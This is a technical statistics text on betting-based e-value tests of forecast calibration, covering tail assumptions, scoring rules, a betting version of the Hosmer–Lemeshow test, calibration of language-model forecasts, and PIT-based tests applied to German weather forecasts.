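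and $\lambda$ can be any number if the condition holds in both directions. Against a constant bias $\delta$, the best stake has size $\delta/\sigma^2$ and yields a growth rate of at least $\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ if the condition holds. A bias of half a standard deviation thus brings the wealth to 20 in about 24 rounds. The comparison between the two kinds of bet carries over, since for a convex score the exponential identification factor is at least as large as the exponential score factor with the same $\psi$.

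Outcomes between $a$ and $b$ always satisfy the condition with $\sigma=(b-a)/2$, by Hoeffding's lemma. The sceptic has no reason to use the exponential factor for such outcomes, because some linear factor $1+\lambda m$ is at least as large on every outcome.

The cost of a wrong tail assumption can be calculated in the normal case. Suppose that the forecasts of the mean are right and the errors are normal, but with standard deviation $s$ where the sceptic assumed a smaller $\sigma$. Each factor then has mean $\exp(\tfrac12\lambda^2(s^2-\sigma^2))$, which is greater than 1, and the excess compounds from round to round. The wealth raised to the power $\sigma^2/s^2$ is still a martingale, however, whatever predictable stakes she chooses. Ville's inequality for that power gives

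$$\mathbb P(W_t\ge1/\alpha\ \text{for some } t)\le\alpha^{\sigma^2/s^2}.$$

If the true standard deviation is 1.2 times the assumed one, the bound on false rejections rises from 5% to 12.5%. If it is twice the assumed one, the bound is 47%. Assuming too large a $\sigma$ only slows the test down. With heavier tails there may be no bound at all. Under a Student $t$ distribution, for example, the exponential moment is infinite for every stake, so no $\psi$ satisfies the condition. A rejection is therefore evidence against the forecast and the tail assumption jointly, and the sceptic cannot tell from the wealth alone which of them failed.

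### Asymptotic e-processes

The obvious remedy is to estimate $\sigma$ from the data. An estimate is never exact, so the resulting process is only approximately an e-process. Statisticians began to work out the guarantees of such processes in 2026, when *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (Chugg, Gauthier and colleagues) gave the first definition of an asymptotic e-process. In this definition, the evaluator collects $B$ outcomes before she starts to monitor, and the expected value of the process at any later stopping time must be at most 1 in the limit as $B$ grows.

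Their example for a mean $x$ replaces the known variance with an estimate. With $S_k$ the sum of the first $k$ errors and $\hat s_k^2$ their estimated variance, the process at round $k\ge B$ is

$$\int\exp\!\Big(\lambda S_k-\tfrac12\lambda^2k\big(\hat s_k^2+1/\log B\big)\Big)\,dF(\lambda),$$

where $F$ spreads the initial money over different stakes. Chugg and colleagues also cap the process at a ceiling that rises with $B$. They need only a bounded moment of order slightly above 2, which a Student $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom has. In exchange, they assume independent observations from one distribution. This is a strong assumption about forecast errors, which often come in calm and turbulent stretches even if every forecast is right. The term $1/\log B$ is also awkward in small samples. It is about 0.22 at $B=100$ in whatever squared units the data have, so it would swamp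 the variance of daily returns recorded as fractions, and the evaluator should rescale her data first.

Massiani, Schulze and Mollenhauer (2026), in *Asymptotic e-processes*, found the definition too strict for the most common kind of wealth process, which multiplies one factor per round. If each factor has mean $1+\varepsilon$, the expected wealth after $n$ rounds can be $(1+\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ that is 1.1 after 100 rounds and 148 after 5,000, and for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$ it grows without limit if monitoring never ends. Their own definition therefore adds a monitoring horizon. The horizon may grow as the approximation improves, as long as the horizon times $\varepsilon$ tends to zero. Ville's inequality then holds in the limit for the rounds up to the horizon. For a fixed $\varepsilon$ and a horizon of $r$ rounds, the probability of a false rejection is at most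 $\alpha(1+\varepsilon)^r$.

Massiani and colleagues show that re-estimating $\sigma$ after every outcome and multiplying the resulting factors can fail even if the estimates converge, because the first factors rest on poor estimates and their errors stay in the product. The evaluator can instead set aside a first batch of outcomes, estimate $\sigma$ from it and use that value in all later factors.

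She can also inflate the estimate of $\sigma$ slightly. The exponential factor gets smaller as $\sigma$ grows, so whenever the inflated estimate is at least the true value, her wealth is at most that of a valid test with the same stakes. Her probability of a false rejection, however long she monitors, is therefore at most $\alpha$ plus the probability that the inflated estimate is still too low. Massiani and colleagues prove the asymptotic version of this for any e-process that decreases in an unknown parameter.

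All of these methods assume a single $\sigma$. If a forecaster's errors in predicting market returns double in size during a crisis, an estimate from the calm months beforehand is too low when the test matters most. An evaluator who can choose what the forecaster reports may then prefer a median or another quantile to a mean, because she can test it without any assumption about the tails.

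## Probability forecasts of yes-or-no events

The problem with tails does not arise for a yes-or-no event, because the outcome $y$ is either 1 or 0 and the stated probability $p$ fixes its whole distribution. The sceptic can therefore bet without further assumptions. She also has so few kinds of bet that we can describe them all.

### Every fair bet names a probability

Take a forecast $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, and an e-value that pays $E(1)$ if the event happens and $E(0)$ if it doesn't. If its expected value under the forecast is exactly 1, then

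$$p\,E(1)+(1-p)\,E(0)=1.$$

Write $\lambda$ for the difference $E(1)-E(0)$. Substituting $E(1)=E(0)+\lambda$ gives $E(0)=1-\lambda p$ and $E(1)=1+\lambda(1-p)$, which is the same as

$$E=1+\lambda(y-p).$$

Let $q=p\,E(1)=p+\lambda p(1-p)$. Since neither payoff is negative and $p\,E(1)+(1-p)E(0)=1$, $q$ lies between 0 and 1, and $(1-p)E(0)=1-q$. This gives $E(1)=q/p$ and $E(0)=(1-q)/(1-p)$, so every bet that is fair at the forecaster's odds is the likelihood ratio of some alternative probability $q$ against $p$. An e-value with a mean below 1 has no advantage, because dividing it by its mean gives a likelihood ratio that is at least as large on both outcomes.

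So every bet the sceptic makes implies a probability for the event, even if she thinks only in stakes. For example, a stake of $-0.2$ against a 70% forecast is equivalent to claiming that the true probability is 65.8%.

When a forecast is exactly 0 or 1, a single observation can be enough to reject calibration. If a forecaster gives an event probability 0 and it happens, the likelihood ratio is infinite.

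The log score is the penalty $-\log p$ if the event happens and $-\log(1-p)$ if it doesn't. Writing $S(p,y)$ for it, we get

$$E=\exp\big(S(p,y)-S(q,y)\big).$$

The exponentiated difference in log score is therefore an e-value, and the logarithm of the sceptic's wealth is the forecaster's total log score minus the sceptic's. In the five days of rain forecasts, the sceptic ended with 2.40 units, so her total penalty was lower than the weather service's by $\log 2.40\approx0.88$.

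### A 70% forecast of a 60% event

Suppose a forecaster says $p = 70\%$ in every round, but the event happens 60% of the time, independently from round to round. A sceptic who suspects $q = 60\%$ could bet the likelihood ratio of 0.6 against 0.7. She could also multiply her wealth by 1 plus the forecaster's Brier score, $(p-y)^2$, minus her own, $(q-y)^2$, where $y$ is the outcome. Or she could place the matching identification bet, which replaces the difference between the two scores with its linear part, $2(p-q)(p-y)$.

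| Bet | Factor if it happens | Factor if not | Growth rate | Expected rounds to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 0.857 | 1.333 | 0.0226 | 133 |
| Linearised Brier | 0.94 | 1.14 | 0.0153 | 196 |
| Raw Brier difference | 0.93 | 1.13 | 0.0053 | 560 |

The last column is $\log 20$ divided by the growth rate, which slightly underestimates the expected number of rounds needed to reach a wealth of 20. By Wald's identity, the expected number of rounds equals the expected log wealth at stopping divided by the growth rate, and wealth overshoots 20 when it crosses. For the likelihood ratio, the overshoot adds at most 13 rounds. Polson and colleagues checked the formula with 200,000 simulated records of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, tested against a fair one. The formula gives 65.6 tosses to reach 20, and the simulated mean was 68.2. The standard deviation was 53, so a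 single record can easily take twice as long as the average.

The linearised Brier bet has the stake $-0.2$, which makes it a likelihood ratio for 65.8%, so its stake is too small for someone who believes 60%. Scaling it up by a factor of 2.38 turns it into the likelihood ratio for 60%. The raw Brier difference always pays $(p-q)^2=0.01$ less than the linearised bet. The growth rate of the linearised bet is only 0.0153, so this loss removes about two thirds of it. Scaling doesn't fix this, because even the best multiple of the raw difference, about 1.1, still needs about 556 rounds.

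### Is log loss the only score that works?

Polson and colleagues claim that the log score is the only proper scoring rule compatible with the supermartingale framework. They exponentiate the difference between two scores, as we did with the log score, and state that every other strictly proper rule gives a factor with mean below 1 under the null hypothesis whenever the two probabilities differ. The resulting wealth is still valid, they say, but shrinks so fast under the null that it is practically uninformative. They advise users of the Brier score to switch to the log score or convert their scores first.

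Part of this is right, and for yes-or-no forecasts we can find out exactly which part. The derivative of a smooth proper score $S(q,y)$ with respect to $q$ always has the form $w(q)(q-y)$, with a weight $w(q)\ge0$. The weight is 2 for the Brier score and $1/(q(1-q))$ for the log score. The expected factor under the forecast $p$ is

$$f(q)=p\,e^{S(p,1)-S(q,1)}+(1-p)\,e^{S(p,0)-S(q,0)},$$

which equals 1 at $q=p$. Differentiating, we find that for $q>p$ the function is falling exactly when

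$$\int_p^q w(s)\,ds\ \le\ \int_p^q\frac{ds}{s(1-s)}.$$

The same argument works for $q<p$. So if $w(s)\le1/(s(1-s))$ everywhere, the exponentiated difference is an e-value for every pair of probabilities. If a continuous weight exceeds that limit anywhere, we can choose $p$ and $q$ close together there and get a mean above 1. The log score is the only score with equality everywhere, and it gives a mean of exactly 1.

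The uniqueness claim holds for exact martingales but fails for supermartingales, and a valid test needs only a supermartingale. The proof by Polson and colleagues expands the mean for small differences between the probabilities and then requires equality, but the supermartingale condition is only an inequality.

The other half of the claim, that every other rule has a mean below 1, is false because the factor depends on the score's scale. Multiplying a proper score by a positive constant $c$ does not change how it ranks forecasters, but it does change the factor. The Brier score times $c$ has weight $2c$, and $1/(s(1-s))$ is never below 4, so the construction is valid for $c\le2$ and invalid for any larger $c$. With a forecast of 0.5 and a rival of 0.6, the mean factor under the null is 0.995 at $c=1$ and 1.039 at $c=4$. Even the log score fails when doubled, with a mean of 1.04 for the same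 pair.

A sceptic who overlooked this and used scale 4 would have an expected wealth of about 44 after 100 rounds against a perfectly calibrated 50% forecaster. Her error rate would still be bounded, because the square root of her wealth is the wealth she would have had at scale 2, which is valid. The probability that her wealth ever reaches 20 is therefore at most $1/\sqrt{20}$, about 22%, instead of 5%.

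A test can be informative even if its expected wealth shrinks under the null. Polson and colleagues use the two-category Brier score, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" and so corresponds to scale 2, the largest valid scale. In their example the forecaster says 50% and the rival says 75%. The expected wealth under the null falls to about 0.61 after 100 rounds, which they take as a sign of weakness. If the rival is right, however, the wealth grows at a rate of 0.125 per round, against 0.131 for the likelihood ratio, and reaches 20 after about 24 rounds instead of 23. For the 70% forecast, the exponentiated Brier difference at scale 2 takes about 150 rounds, compared with 560 for the raw difference. A sceptic who can choose freely should still use the likelihood ratio, because its expected wealth does not shrink under the null, but people who already keep Brier scores lose little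 by exponentiating them at the right scale.

### An e-value version of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test

The sceptic in these examples knew which probability to name. Usually she has to estimate it, and the error may depend on the forecast. For example, a model's 10% forecasts may be too low and its 80% forecasts too high.

Since 1980 the usual test for calibration has been that of David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow, which is especially common in medicine. It sorts the forecasts into bins, typically ten of equal size, and compares the number of events in each bin with the number that the forecasts imply. If the forecasts are calibrated, the sum of the squared differences, each divided by the expected count, approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. The test's weakness is that its result can depend on the number of bins and the treatment of forecasts on a boundary, and the method specifies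 neither.

Henzi, Puke, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Hosmer-Lemeshow Test*, use a bet instead of bins. They test whether events with forecast $p$ happen with probability $p$, assuming independent pairs of forecast and outcome. The bettor estimates the true probability as a function of the forecast by isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing curve that best fits the outcomes, and uses the curve's height at each new forecast as her $q$.

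Independent pairs have no natural order, so an analyst could reorder them until the wealth was large. The ideal version of the test therefore averages the final wealth over all possible orders. Henzi and colleagues prove that the expected logarithm of this average grows in proportion to the sample size under essentially every departure from calibration, minus a term of order $\sqrt n\log n$ due to estimation. This holds even though the true curve need not be non-decreasing, because its best non-decreasing approximation equals the forecast everywhere only if the forecasts are calibrated. Where the approximation is strictly rising, it coincides with the true curve, and where it is flat, it cannot equal the forecast throughout, since the forecast varies along the flat stretch.

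Nobody can average over all orders of a thousand observations, so the feasible version splits the data:

1. Draw a random part of the data, for example half, and fit the isotonic curve to it.
2. Pull the curve slightly away from 0 and 1, by adding half an event and one observation to each group that the fit has pooled. Otherwise one surprising outcome could reduce the wealth to zero for good.
3. Bet on the remaining observations with the likelihood ratio of the curve against the forecasts, and multiply the factors.
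4. Repeat with many random splits and average the results.

Each product is an e-value because its curve was fitted without the outcomes used in its bets, and the average of the products is also an e-value. But the average is valid only for a fixed sample, so the sceptic may not recompute it every week and stop when it passes 20. If the forecasts arrive in time order, she can instead fit the curve to past data only and bet on the next outcome. Her wealth is then a test martingale, provided that each forecast is calibrated given the earlier forecasts and outcomes. Henzi and colleagues leave the power guarantee for this sequential version to future work.

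They simulated outcomes from a logistic model with a quadratic term and forecasts from a model without it. When the forecasts were calibrated, the e-value test at the 5% level rejected in 0% to 1% of 1,000 runs, and the classical test in 4.5% to 6.2%. With more than about 2,000 observations, the e-value test reliably detected misspecification that earlier literature called slight, but it had less power than the classical test throughout. An oracle version, which bet with the true probabilities, had nearly as much power as the classical test, so most of the loss comes from having to learn $q$ and using half the data to do so.

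Henzi and colleagues don't consider the lost power a problem, because people often run Hosmer–Lemeshow tests on huge data sets, where critics complain that the tests reject even acceptable models. This defence is weak, because trivial rejections are a reason to report how large the miscalibration is, and the lost power matters when there are only a few hundred patients.

The better argument for the e-value is its stability, which Henzi and colleagues illustrate with data on 30,000 card holders from Taiwan's 2005 credit card crisis, 22% of whom defaulted. They fitted a logistic regression to 12,000 card holders, used another 12,000 for recalibration, and tested the forecasts on the remaining 6,000. They ran the classical test with 80 reasonable binnings, combining 5 to 20 bins with five rules for drawing the boundaries.

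| Forecasts | E-value | Range of classical p-values |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic model | $7.0\times10^{28}$ | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| Same model, fitted to 24,000 | $9.6\times10^{22}$ | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| After isotonic recalibration | 20.04 | 0.00 to 0.91 |
| After recalibration averaged over 100 resamples | 6.14 | 0.00 to 0.53 |

Both methods reject the raw logistic model. For the recalibrated forecasts, the result of the classical test depends on how the bin boundaries are set. With ten bins, the five boundary rules gave p-values of 0.26, 0.67, 0.19, 0.00 and 0.36 for the same forecasts, so an analyst can get either verdict by choosing the rule.

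The e-value also depends on an arbitrary element, the random splits. With 10,000 splits, nearly all of the 500 random seeds that Henzi and colleagues tried gave the isotonic forecasts an e-value between 16 and 27. The threshold of 20 lies inside that range, so whether the test rejects at the 5% level depends on the seed. However, e-values of 16 and 27 represent similar amounts of evidence, unlike p-values of 0.00 and 0.91. With only 100 splits, the e-value for the second set of recalibrated forecasts exceeded 20 for 17 of the 500 seeds, and with 1,000 or more splits it never did.

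### Comparing neighbours instead of betting

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, remove the bins in another way. They start from the expected calibration error, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the true frequency among cases with that forecast. Binned estimates of this error are biased upwards in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average estimate with ten bins is 0.017. This corresponds to a typical error of 13 percentage points, although the true error is zero.

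Their alternative, rankECE, sorts the cases by forecast, $z_{(1)}\le\dots\le z_{(n)}$, and multiplies the errors of neighbours:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\big(y_{(i)}-z_{(i)}\big)\big(y_{(i+1)}-z_{(i+1)}\big).$$

Neighbouring cases have nearly the same forecast. If the model is calibrated, their errors are independent with mean zero, so the products of these errors average about zero. If the true frequency near that forecast differs from it by $r$ in either direction, the products average about $r^2$. The expected value of the statistic never exceeds the true calibration error, and with four or more cases this expected value is zero only if the model is perfectly calibrated.

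Under the null, the statistic divided by its estimated standard error is approximately normal, which gives a test. Chatterjee and Barber also give a version based on a concentration inequality, which is valid in finite samples but noticeably less powerful. In their simulations, the normal version had about the same power as a much slower kernel-based test. Both versions require the evaluator to fix the sample size in advance, so neither is valid if the evaluator checks the results daily.

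How rankECE compares with a bet depends on the kind of miscalibration. When forecasts are spread narrowly around 70% and the events happen ten points less often than stated, the products of neighbouring errors average 0.01, with a standard deviation of about 0.21 per case under the null. The normal version of rankECE then needs roughly 3,200 cases to reject at the 5% level with 80% power. A fixed-sample test of the average error needs about 140, and the likelihood ratio reaches 20 after 133 cases on average. rankECE needs more cases here because multiplying neighbouring errors discards the information that the forecasts are all too high.

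The ranking reverses in an example of Chatterjee and Barber's in which the true frequency lies 20 percentage points above the forecast in 25 narrow bands and 20 points below it in the 25 bands between them. With 1,000 cases, the expected value of rankECE is about 0.036, roughly five times its standard error under the null. A bettor restricted to non-decreasing curves can follow this pattern only crudely. She would need about 550 rounds to reach an e-value of 20 even if she knew the best such curve from the start, and more in practice because she first has to learn its 25 steps. A bettor who knew the true pattern would need about 30 rounds. Miscalibration that oscillates like this is rare in practice, whereas a steady bias is common.

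### Forecasts by language models

Language models now issue many probability forecasts of yes-or-no events, and evaluators mostly score them after the events resolve. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scored several models on 1,367 events resolved by October 2025. All of them had a smaller calibration error than prediction-market prices, and the best had Brier scores similar to the market's, though none would have broken even by betting there. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) drew 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 resolved markets on the prediction site Polymarket, and split each model's Brier score into parts for calibration, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and the uncertainty of the events themselves. Both evaluations use a fixed set of resolved questions. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) does use betting, through e-values of the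 form $1+\lambda(\cdot)$, but it tests a model's average score over a set of items rather than the calibration of its stated probabilities.

A sceptic betting against such forecasts has to watch the order in which questions close. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hidden fair coin that decides whether a whole series of later flips leans towards heads or towards tails. A forecaster who must state every probability before the first flip is calibrated if she says 50% each time. But if the lean is two to one, a sceptic who splits her money between a heads bettor and a tails bettor will multiply it by 20 after about 65 flips, although the forecaster could not have known better. This is because the sceptic is testing calibration given the earlier outcomes, which the forecaster never saw. The same problem arises when a model is asked a hundred questions about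 one election on the same day. For such a batch the sceptic can average the e-values instead of multiplying them, but the test then loses much of its power.

Outcomes are often missing, for instance when a company uses a model to sort customer messages and nobody checks the labels. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) shows that one can still bet if the questions are logically related. In an earlier audit that Kato cites, a commercial model was asked about three mutually exclusive labels, one at a time, and its three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. A bettor who sold a one-unit ticket on each label, priced at the model's probability, would take in 1.14 on average and pay out at most 1, whatever the true labels were. The average calibration error over the three questions is therefore at least $0.14/3\approx0.047$.

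Kato's method generalises this. In each round the bettor fixes her stakes before she sees the answers and counts only the profit she would make in the worst logically possible case. This gives a lower bound on the calibration error, called a certificate, which has a fixed-sample version and an anytime-valid version. Both assume that the sets of answers are independent draws from one distribution. In a preregistered study of four predictors on two data sets, seven of the eight combinations met the criterion for collecting confirmation data, and all seven certificates were positive, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194.

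Contradictory answers on a single input do not prove that either answer is miscalibrated given its own value. Suppose that a model always predicts an event $A$ correctly with a probability of 0 or 1, but always gives "not $A$" a probability of 50%, and that $A$ happens half the time. Its two answers never add up to 1, yet each is calibrated in this sense. Conversely, a model whose answers are perfectly coherent always gets a certificate of zero, however wrong they are.

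Some providers show only a model's answer, so its probabilities are hidden even when the outcomes are known. In *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) use a setting in some programming interfaces that adds a constant to the model's internal score for a chosen word. If the model can answer only yes or no, and $-\log(t/(1-t))$ is added to its score for "yes", it answers yes exactly when its hidden probability of yes is at least $t$. With one such query per question, they estimate calibration error and proper scores from a fixed sample.

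The same query is enough for a sequential bet. If the answer is yes and the model is calibrated, the event has a probability of at least $t$, so $1+\lambda(t-y)$ is an e-value for any stake $\lambda$ between 0 and $1/(1-t)$. The sceptic can bet only that a yes overstates the probability or that a no understates it. She loses some power because she bets against $t$ instead of the model's unstated probability.

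## Forecasts of a whole distribution

A forecast of a yes-or-no event needs only one probability, but a forecast of tomorrow's temperature gives a probability to every range of values, and any of those probabilities can be wrong. Arnold and colleagues convert each forecast and its outcome into one number between 0 and 1, which is uniformly distributed if the forecast is right. The sceptic then bets that these numbers are not uniformly distributed.

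### The probability integral transform

A forecast's cumulative distribution function $F$ gives the stated probability $F(y)$ of an outcome at or below $y$. The probability integral transform, or PIT, is the value of $F$ at the actual outcome $Y$, written $Z=F(Y)$. If the forecast for tomorrow is a normal distribution with mean 15 degrees and standard deviation 2, and the temperature is 17 degrees, the PIT is 0.84. If a continuous forecast is correct, the outcome falls at or below its $\tau$-quantile with probability $\tau$, so $\mathbb P(Z\le\tau)=\tau$ for every $\tau$, and $Z$ is uniform on (0,1). Statisticians call a forecast with a uniform PIT probabilistically calibrated.

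Rainfall needs a small change, because a forecast may put 60% of its probability on exactly zero. Every dry day would then have a PIT of 0.6. The remedy is to spread such values at random over the jump. With $F(Y-)$ for the stated probability of an outcome strictly below $Y$, and $V$ a random number drawn uniformly from (0,1),

$$Z=F(Y-)+V\,\big(F(Y)-F(Y-)\big).$$

A dry day now gets a PIT drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.6. Because the draw is random, two evaluators with the same rainfall record can end up with somewhat different wealth.

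Forecasters have long plotted histograms of their PITs because the shape shows how the forecasts are wrong. If outcomes tend to be higher than forecast, the PITs pile up near 1. Forecasts that are too narrow produce a U shape, since too many outcomes land in the tails, and forecasts that are too wide produce a hump in the middle.

Weather services often issue an ensemble instead of a distribution. They run a numerical model $M$ times, typically 20 to 50, from slightly different starting conditions, and each run gives one member of the ensemble. The rank of the outcome is 1 plus the number of members below it. If $N$ members equal the outcome, as happens with zero rainfall, the evaluator picks one of the $N+1$ possible ranks at random. If the outcome behaves like one more run of the model, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $M+1$, and the ensemble is rank calibrated.

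For a sequence of one-step-ahead forecasts, Arnold and colleagues require that $Z_t$ be uniform given all earlier PITs, which makes the PITs independent as well as uniform. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) calls this combination "complete calibration" and checks it with a battery of standard tests. For instance, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the observed distribution of the PITs and the uniform distribution, and the chi-square test compares counts in bins. All of these tests are designed for a sample size fixed in advance.

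### Any density is a bet

Let $f$ be any non-negative function on (0,1) that integrates to 1, in other words a probability density. If $Z$ is uniform,

$$\mathbb E[f(Z)]=\int_0^1 f(z)\,dz=1,$$

so $f(Z)$ is an e-value. The converse also holds, because a non-negative function of $Z$ with mean exactly 1 under uniformity is a density. Validity is therefore easy here, and the difficulty lies in choosing a density that makes money.

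Each density $f$ on $(0,1)$ corresponds to a rival forecast. If the forecaster's distribution $F$ has density $F'(y)$, then $g(y)=f(F(y))\,F'(y)$ is also a density. The sceptic's factor $f(F(y))$ equals $g(y)/F'(y)$, which is the likelihood ratio of her rival forecast against the original, as it was for rain probabilities.

The main proposal of Arnold and colleagues is the beta density,

$$f(z)=\frac{z^{a-1}(1-z)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)},\qquad a,b>0,$$

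where $B(a,b)$ is the constant that makes it integrate to 1. With $a=b=1$ it is flat and the sceptic does not bet. Other values cover the common errors.

| $a,\ b$ | Fault that pays | Factor at $z=0.05$ | at $z=0.5$ | at $z=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | Outcomes higher than forecast | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| ½, ½ | Forecasts too narrow | 1.46 | 0.64 | 1.46 |
| 2, 2 | Forecasts too wide | 0.29 | 1.50 | 0.29 |

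The sceptic rarely knows beforehand how the forecasts are miscalibrated, so she estimates $a$ and $b$ by maximum likelihood from the PITs up to yesterday and uses the fitted density to bet today. The estimate is predictable, so the product of the factors is a test martingale. In 1947, Abraham Wald suggested betting on running estimates.

Early estimates are poor, so Arnold and colleagues set the first ten factors to 1 and start betting on day 11. They also keep both parameters between 0.001 and 100.

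A kernel density estimate can take shapes that no beta density can. It places a small bump $K$ of width $c$ on each of the $k$ past values $z_i$ and averages them:

$$f(z)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\frac1c\,K\!\left(\frac{z-z_i}{c}\right).$$

Bumps near 0 or 1 extend past the edge of the interval, so the estimate needs a correction there, and the corrected estimate may not integrate to 1. Arnold and colleagues rescale it on a grid of 101 points, so the expected factor equals 1 only up to the grid's approximation error. The usual rules for choosing the width aim for a small squared error in the density rather than fast growth of wealth.

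PIT values of exactly 0 or 1 have probability zero under the null hypothesis, but they occur in most real data sets, for example through rounding. They make the maximum likelihood estimate diverge and can produce a factor of zero or infinity. Arnold and colleagues leave them out of the estimate and set their factor to 1, which doesn't affect validity. They argue that such values hardly matter if they are rare, and that if they are frequent, no test is needed because uniformity is obviously false. However, the rule discards some strong evidence against a forecast. In double-precision arithmetic, a normal forecast has a PIT of exactly 1 for any outcome more than about 8.3 standard deviations above its mean.

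A kernel estimate can also be zero in a region with no past values, and one outcome there would wipe out the sceptic's wealth for good. To prevent this, Arnold and colleagues replace each factor $E_t$ by

$$\frac1t+\Big(1-\frac1t\Big)E_t.$$

This amounts to holding back a fraction $1/t$ of the money. The reserve is large at the start, when the estimates are worst, and shrinks as they improve.

For ensembles, the factor is $(M+1)\,p(R)$, where $R$ is the rank and $p$ is the sceptic's probability for it. The beta-binomial distribution is the natural counterpart of the beta density, since it also has two parameters and can rise, fall, bulge or form a U:

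$$p(r)=\binom{M}{r-1}\frac{B(a+r-1,\;b+M+1-r)}{B(a,b)}.$$

Here Arnold and colleagues wait for 20 observations, because with ten the estimates diverged in some simulations.

The sceptic could instead bet using the past frequency of each rank, after adding one artificial observation per rank so that none has probability zero. This method can learn any pattern, but slowly. Suppose that an ensemble has 20 members and that 357 outcomes fall on the 21 ranks equally often. A sceptic who bets this way from the first day finishes with about $6\times10^{-14}$ units, whatever the order of the outcomes, because she has to learn 20 separate frequencies. If the forecasts had a real fault, her bets would have to recover a loss of this size before she could reject. The beta-binomial bettor loses less because that method estimates only two parameters.

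### When the forecast is a set of quantiles

Some forecasters publish only a few quantiles of their distribution. Suppose the forecast quantiles of tomorrow's temperature at levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are 12, 15 and 18 degrees, and the outcome is 16 degrees. The PIT must then lie between 0.5 and 0.75, but its exact value is unknown.

Arnold and colleagues use both ends of this interval. They call one end the upper quantile PIT, which is the PIT under the distribution that moves all the probability between two neighbouring quantiles to the upper one. The other end is the lower quantile PIT, for which the probability moves to the lower quantile. The names are confusing because the upper quantile PIT is the smaller number, here 0.5.

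If the quantiles are right, the true PIT is uniform and lies between the two. The upper quantile PIT is then stochastically smaller than a uniform variable, meaning it is at or below $z$ with probability at least $z$, for every $z$. The lower quantile PIT is stochastically larger. This null hypothesis is broader than uniformity, so an arbitrary density is no longer a valid bet. For example, a variable that is always 0 is stochastically smaller than a uniform one, but a density that equals 2 on the lower half of the interval and 0 on the upper half always gives a factor of 2 for it.

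An increasing density avoids the problem. If a variable tends to be smaller than a uniform one, an increasing density evaluated at that variable has a mean of at most 1, its mean under uniformity. Arnold and colleagues prove that, apart from changes at isolated points, a density is an e-value for this hypothesis only if it is increasing. For the lower quantile PIT, the density must be decreasing. The sceptic therefore fits an increasing density to the past upper values and a decreasing one to the past lower values, and uses the average of the two factors in each round. She can still bet on the spread of the forecasts, because the average of an increasing and a decreasing density may be U-shaped or humped.

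They compare two estimators for fitting the density. The Grenander estimator is a step function, the maximum likelihood estimate among all monotone densities. The Bernstein estimator is a smooth mixture of beta densities, with weights chosen to keep it monotone. The step function has an advantage if the quantile levels are evenly spaced, because the quantile PITs then take only a few values. With 19 levels, the upper values are 0, 0.05 and so on up to 0.95. A smooth increasing density gives an e-value equal to its value at the left end of each interval of length 0.05, where it is lowest. A density that is constant on the interval, with the same average, gives an e-value equal to that average, which is at least as large.

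### How the bets compare with standard tests

Arnold and colleagues simulated 360 independent outcomes from a standard normal distribution and issued normal forecasts with mean $\varepsilon$ and variance $1+\delta$. Both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ ranged from $-0.5$ to $0.5$ in steps of 0.1. They ran each combination 5,000 times at the 5% level and stopped betting as soon as the wealth reached 20.

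| Form of the forecast | Standard test | How the bets did |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Beta and kernel bets better on spread, worse on bias |
| Ensemble of 20 | Chi-square | Beta-binomial bet most sensitive, past frequencies weak |
| 19 quantiles | One-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov, twice | Grenander bet better on spread, worse on bias; Bernstein bet weaker |

The beta bet generally beat the kernel bet, by a margin that shrank with larger samples. In tests of only whether the PITs were stochastically larger than uniform, the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test had more power, though the Bernstein bet came close when the forecasts were too narrow.

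The contrast between bias and spread arises because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses only the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. A forecast variance of 1.5 instead of 1 produces a gap of 0.049, and a bias of 0.27 produces a gap of 0.107. A sceptic who knows the truth has the same growth rate, 0.036, against both forecasts. With 360 observations the test rejects at a gap of about 0.072, so it will usually detect the bias and miss the error in spread.

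These rejection rates depend on the evaluator being free to stop as soon as the wealth passes 20. If she checks the wealth only after day 360, she rejects less often than the standard tests do, because the wealth may have passed 20 earlier and fallen back. The simulated faults were also constant over time, which suits a method that learns from the past.

### Weather forecasts for 22 German stations

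Real forecasting errors change with the seasons and whenever someone modifies the model. Arnold and colleagues examined forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and precipitation at 22 weather stations in Germany, made one, two and three days ahead. They started with the 50-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Its biases and errors of spread are well known, so they corrected it statistically with data from 2002 to 2008. For temperature, the corrected forecast is a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on those of the ensemble. They tested the corrected forecasts on about 1,870 days from 2009 to March 2014.

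They used the first 366 of these days only to estimate the shape of the PIT distribution, and bet with the kernel density from then on. On these data the beta density had less power than the kernel density, because the shape of the PIT distribution was sometimes too complicated for a beta density to fit. This often happened where different kinds of error overlapped over the five years.

Arnold and colleagues report that the sceptic reached wealth above $10^8$ after 10 to 71 days of betting against the raw one-day-ahead ensembles, for every station and variable. With 51 ranks, each bet can multiply the sceptic's wealth by up to 51, so the wealth grows fast when outcomes often fall outside the ensemble's range.

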